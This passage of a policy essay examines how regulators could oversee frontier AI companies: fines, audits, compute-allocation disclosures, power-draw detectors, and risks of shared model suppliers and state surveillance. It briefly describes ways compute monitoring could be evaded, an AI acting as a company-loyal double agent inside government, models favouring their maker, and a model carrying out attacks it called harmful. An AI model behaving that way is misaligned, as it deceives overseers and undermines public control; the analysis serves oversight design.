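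A company that breaks the rules, refuses access or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission also has help from 60 independent experts, whom Europe appointed in June 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

Powers like these could greatly change the next investigation of a company like OpenAI. The investigators in the summer had to accept OpenAI's choice of dates, whereas the Commission can demand more and fine a company that refuses. This works only if the Commission has staff skilled enough to know what to ask for and notice when something is missing. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company might argue that the Commission has no authority over a model it uses only internally.

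The maximum fine, three per cent of annual turnover, is about 11 days' sales. If the Commission caught half of all violations, that fine would deter a risk-neutral company only from violations worth less than about five and a half days' sales, and a few weeks' lead over a competitor could be worth more. American penalties are smaller still. Illinois passed a law on frontier AI in July 2026 with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is about what OpenAI spends on compute every ten minutes.

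Losing the European market would hurt a company much more than any of these fines. It would also hurt every European business that depended on the model, so the Commission may hesitate to use the power, and companies may count on that. Partial restrictions, such as a ban on new customers, would be easier to carry out.

Sanctions also need evidence. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that rare audits can deter misconduct by AI agents if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agents can't learn in advance when an audit is coming.

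Companies object that inspections expose trade secrets and give thieves another way to steal a model. Inspectors can reduce both risks by working on the company's premises, as METR's team did, though this slows the work. The Commission's powers are four months old, and nobody knows yet how well they will work against a company that resists.

### Making companies prove compliance or pay for oversight

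Suppose a regulator tests a new model and the results are unclear. The company can sell the model if the regulator has to prove it dangerous, but not if the company has to prove it safe. Moving the burden of proof to the company therefore makes it use its own compute to settle the question.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for something like this in June 2026. Under his plan, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk, including hacking and biological weapons. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as American regulators can ground an aircraft.

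The comparison with aircraft depends on having agreed standards. Engineers know how to show that a wing will hold, but nobody knows how to show that an AI model will behave well when it no longer detects signs of a test. A strict burden of proof could keep useful models off the market indefinitely, while a loose one would encourage companies to overwhelm the regulator with reassuring documents. Anthropic's proposed rules would address part of the second problem by having an independent evaluator examine the company's full risk report and its most capable models, question the company, and publish a review that includes any disagreements.

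*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), an older proposal, would make regulated companies pay for their own oversight. Governments would decide what outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Every company in the industry would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. A regulator that oversaw banks, for example, might build its own AI tools and require its clients to let it sample their transactions automatically.

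The private regulators would compete with one another, so they would have a reason to invest in better tools. Hadfield and Clark think such tools are essential and unlikely to come from the public sector. The industry would also pay for its oversight directly, without the government having to guess how much compute a regulator needs. (Clark works at Anthropic and Hadfield had a position at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, so both had ties to companies that such a system would regulate.)

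The scheme works only if the government can measure the outcomes. It can count fraudulent transactions after they happen, but not catastrophes that haven't happened yet. Companies would also prefer a lenient regulator, and regulators might relax their standards to win business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, firms that issued risky securities paid agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave many of those securities their highest rating.

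Auditors can be much more truthful when the companies they audit don't choose them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. A regulatory market could use the same arrangement, although private regulators that don't have to win clients would have less reason to innovate.

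American states have started with simpler requirements. From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

California passed two laws on auditing in September. One requires a state agency to set up a system for approving "independent verification organizations" by 2028, but no company has to use one. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets a company pay market rates for its assessment, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues the company for harm, an audit counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The other law requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029.

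Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both Californian laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said they would add to a patchwork of state rules before national and international standards were ready. Other business groups had complained that the supply of competent AI auditors was "virtually non-existent". That is a good reason to start slowly, but a guaranteed market for audits, as in Illinois, is also the most obvious way to create more auditors.

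### Selling internal models and training them to obey the law

An auditor may not have a model as good as the company's own, and extra tokens often can't make up for a worse model. Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. An auditor could then use the same model as the company, though it would still have less inference compute.

One objection is that criminals could buy the model too, which is why Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the public. Foreign competitors could also train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. A narrower rule could require companies to sell only to approved overseers and makers of critical software. That would keep much of the benefit, but whoever chose the buyers could leave out an agency that needed the model, as happened to CISA with Mythos Preview.

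Another rule, a "deployment lag", would slow the company down by letting it use only models at least several months old in its own AI research. If it put its newest models on sale within that time, overseers would have models at least as good as those speeding up the company's research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think a limit on research compute would be about as good as a lag or slightly better, and they would ideally combine the two.

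Cotra also wants companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to train a secret loyalty into them. If this worked, a company's own model would refuse to help it hide something from a regulator. Using more chips to run more copies wouldn't help the company, because every copy would refuse.

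Training isn't yet reliable enough to make models obey the law. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 carried out attacks that, when asked, it described as harmful. The law is also often unclear, as the tax schemes show, and a model used in many countries would have to follow conflicting laws. A model that obeyed every law would also help repressive governments enforce repressive laws. Requiring models to obey only laws against serious crimes that nearly every country punishes would avoid the worst conflicts, but would leave out most tax and market rules.

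An outside party would have to verify both of Cotra's measures. To verify the first, it would need to confirm that the company wasn't running a better model somewhere else, largely by accounting for the company's chips.

### Rules that wait for cheap compliance

AI could also make rules cheaper to follow. Much compliance work is gathering information and writing reports, which AI models do well. In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI to take over a large part of this work, including some safety tests of AI models. Frazier, who warned of a "tokenocracy", usually favours less regulation than Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI.

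Their most original idea is an "automatability trigger", a clause that brings a law into force only when AI can do the compliance work cheaply and accurately. Those who fear regulating too early would get a delay, and those who fear never regulating would get a law already on the books. Their example is an invented law against exporting neural networks with certain dangerous abilities. It would take effect one month after the commerce secretary found that an AI system existed that

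- could tell whether a network was covered, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 per cent;
- was available to every affected firm on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per network;
- produced a summary that a person could easily check.

The price limit would help small firms, which often struggle more than large firms with fixed compliance costs. The error limits are less strict than they sound. If a regulator checked 1,000 networks and only 10 were dangerous, the system would flag nearly all of those and about 10 harmless ones, so about half its warnings would be wrong. A 1 per cent error rate on ordinary networks is also weak evidence of how the system would perform on networks whose developers have tried to disguise them. A better trigger would apply the error limits to tests in which a skilled team tried to fool the system.

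O'Keefe and Frazier admit that nothing in their example forces the commerce secretary to act, so a government hostile to regulation could postpone the law indefinitely. Legislators could add a deadline or let an independent body decide. They also accept that some dangers may arrive before the compliance tools do; a trigger would only delay regulation of those dangers.

AI won't make compliance free. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) cites an estimate that an average firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. AI could cut much of that, but it can't shorten a compulsory waiting period or replace human testers where the law requires them. The largest cost of a rule may be the opportunities a firm gives up by complying with it.

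O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators treat proper use of an approved compliance system as evidence that a firm is following the rules, and inspect such firms less often. This would save regulators time, but it would also give firms a reason to focus on passing the system's checks instead of obeying the law. The regulator could still overrule the system, and would need to inspect some firms at random to find out when it should. Regulators will also need to automate their own work, or automated reports will arrive faster than anyone can read them.

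### Auditing how companies divide their compute

A regulator can also oversee a company's compute itself. A company needs many chips to develop a better model, and chips are easier to monitor than the company's intentions. In an open letter in late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools for slowing, or "pacing", automated AI development. Several researchers have since proposed that companies report how they divide their compute and let auditors check those reports.

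In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out a scheme for AI companies to disclose how they use their computing power. A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and what data it used. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't, such as serving customers or running safety checks. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it said did not make its models more capable. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure.

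In one of their examples, a slowdown cuts the share of a company's compute spent on capability research from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share spent on customers from 19 to 51 per cent. The company keeps all its chips and can earn money from those it moves. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself very rapidly, by about a year. They don't think this would be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the year to set up stronger rules. They published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

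Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any rule to slow AI development would need audits of how companies use their compute. Even a rule that never mentions compute, such as a deployment lag, fails if a company can break it on chips nobody is watching. An auditor therefore has to check that the known chips are doing what the company says and that the company has no hidden chips.

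Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method isn't robust enough for a company under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of total compute, a company reporting 15 per cent for capability research might be using 21 per cent. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, 6 per cent was about 104,000 H100-equivalents, or 19 times the computing power of Isambard-AI. Under the same assumptions as before, these could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four weeks. So auditors could confirm that a company had slowed down a lot, but they couldn't rule out a large secret project.

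Physical measurements might reduce the error. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current that an AI chip draws and trained a detector only on the patterns of permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches in which the chip was doing forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the training alternated with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. Like Freivalds' check, this takes far less computing power than the work it verifies.

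The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An auditor could ignore any that didn't appear on many chips at once, because large training runs use thousands of chips together. The detector also relies on an untampered recording of permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the detector can miss forbidden training with no sign of a problem.

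Developers might also split up or modify their work so that compute rules don't apply to it. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think that information available to cloud companies would probably reveal this. Forethought is more doubtful about reliable detection in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, because a violator with millions of expert-level AIs could have them search the monitoring system for weaknesses. The post suggests building safeguards into AI systems worldwide that block this kind of search. Overseers would do best to install the monitoring system before such AIs exist.

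The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, objects to the slowdown itself, warning that slowing AI could delay new medicines and economic growth. The institute would act only if automated AI research crossed thresholds set in advance. That would avoid some unnecessary delays, but someone would still have to detect that a company had crossed a threshold.

Another common fear is that China would overtake a slower United States. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's main advantage is about nine times as much AI compute, not a few months' lead in research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would progress more slowly too, because they would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced algorithms to steal. Both arguments weaken if China gets many more chips.

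### When the state has the advantage

A state with far more compute than the people it watches could enforce the law much better than any state has before. This would help honest taxpayers but harm anyone living under unjust laws or accused by mistake.

Spying on everyone used to take too many people. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million and still couldn't read everything. Suppose that 70 million people each write and receive 5,000 tokens of messages a day. One person's daily messages would take about 15 minutes to read, so reading everyone's would take more than two million full-time readers. At 10 cents per million tokens, an invented but plausible price for a cheap model, AI could read them all for $35,000 a day, or about $13 million a year, which is about a seventh of AISI's budget.

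Once reading people's records takes this little effort, only limits on what the state may collect and search can protect their privacy. A government could keep databases separate, require a warrant to link them and let an independent body inspect the search logs. The Consolidated Audit Trail has a small safeguard of this kind, since investigators have to ask a broker for a customer's name. Such limits will sometimes protect criminals, and officials will usually be able to point to a case they could have solved without the limits.

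Better detection also makes old penalties too harsh, because the fine needed to deter an offence falls as the chance of detection rises. If drivers save $10 by parking illegally and wardens catch 5 per cent of them, the fine must be more than $200 to deter a risk-neutral driver. If cameras catch everyone, any fine above $10 is enough. A city that installed cameras and kept the old fine would collect a lot of money from people who overstayed by a minute. Supporters of automatic enforcement fairly argue that it treats everyone alike, whereas wardens and police officers choose whom to stop. But legislators should lower fines as detection improves, and cities that have come to rely on the revenue may resist.

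Mistakes also spread faster when a machine makes them. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a scheme called Robodebt to find people who had received too much in benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and often divided it evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was then unemployed for six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while claiming benefits. The government told such people they owed money unless they could show otherwise. In 2021 a federal judge found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

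The calculation needed hardly any compute. The harm came from sending out demands with little human checking and making people disprove them, often by finding payslips several years old. A more capable model might have detected the flaw in the method, but it could also have written more convincing letters for the false debts.

Small firms and ordinary citizens would struggle most in such a system, because an agency can generate a thousand decisions in the time it takes someone to contest one. AI may help them reply, but an agency that sends out decisions automatically may also reject appeals automatically. It would help to keep the burden of proof on the state, pause collection during an appeal and have a person make the final decision. Legislators could also set aside part of every AI enforcement budget to help people contest the decisions. These protections would slow enforcement and let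 some guilty people delay payment, but that seems acceptable after Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used automation to issue unlawful welfare debts.

O'Keefe and Frazier agree that governments should automate carefully, but warn against using caution as an excuse for doing nothing. A regulator without AI will increasingly be unable to do its job, but most of the powers that would help it control a dominant AI company would also help a malicious government control everybody else. Linch, a reader who replied to Cotra's essay, thinks the executive branch is more likely to take partial or full control of AI companies, including what their models are trained to value, than a company is to overpower the state. Lifland and colleagues say that rules based on risk assessments hold up less well against a malicious or incompetent government. A fixed limit on compute gives officials less discretion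 to favour their friends, though it can't adapt when a small model turns out to be dangerous.

### When both sides use the same supplier

The overseer and the evader may both rent their models from the same AI company. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's new laws will govern the auditing of AI companies, while some state agencies use Anthropic's Claude. The investigators at OpenAI used the company's credits to run one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

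If the supplier isn't under investigation, a shared model can make the contest fairer. A tax authority and a restaurant that both use Claude have equally good models, and neither gains much from using more tokens on a simple return. But the supplier can favour one side without either knowing, by giving it a new model first, charging it less or allowing it more tokens per minute. Depending on its contracts, the supplier may also be able to see what both sides are asking. Because both use the same model, the authority will tend to overlook whatever the restaurant's adviser overlooked. An adviser who wanted to cheat could also test the return on a copy of the authority's assistant.

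The problem is worst when the overseer is investigating the company that supplies its AI. The company could see which questions the investigators were asking, cut off their access, or train the model to judge it favorably. A bigger budget would not solve this, because the overseer would spend it on the same company's AI. Cotra describes an extreme version in which the police and the army depend on a single company's AI. If that AI were loyal to the company, it could act as a double agent throughout the government.

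Contracts can deal with the simpler dangers. A government can require a supplier not to read its agencies' prompts, to give them the same models as its best customers, and to give long notice before ending the service. It can also put these terms into law, because a contract gives little protection if only one company sells a good enough model and that company would rather lose the customer than comply.

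An agency can also check whether the model favours its maker. It could run the model twice on a large set of case files, changing only the name of the company under investigation, and compare how leniently the model treats its maker and other companies. This takes many runs but little staff time, so it is a good use for additional compute. The test would reveal a crude bias but would probably miss one that appeared only when the model was confident that a case was real.

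A safer precaution is for an agency to keep a second model from a different developer, and an open-weight model on a public computer for the most sensitive cases. The open model will usually be some months behind the best closed models, and the agency has to pay people to maintain it. But its developer can't monitor how the agency uses it or switch it off. If a government builds only a small public computer for its regulators, running an open model for these cases may be the best use of it.
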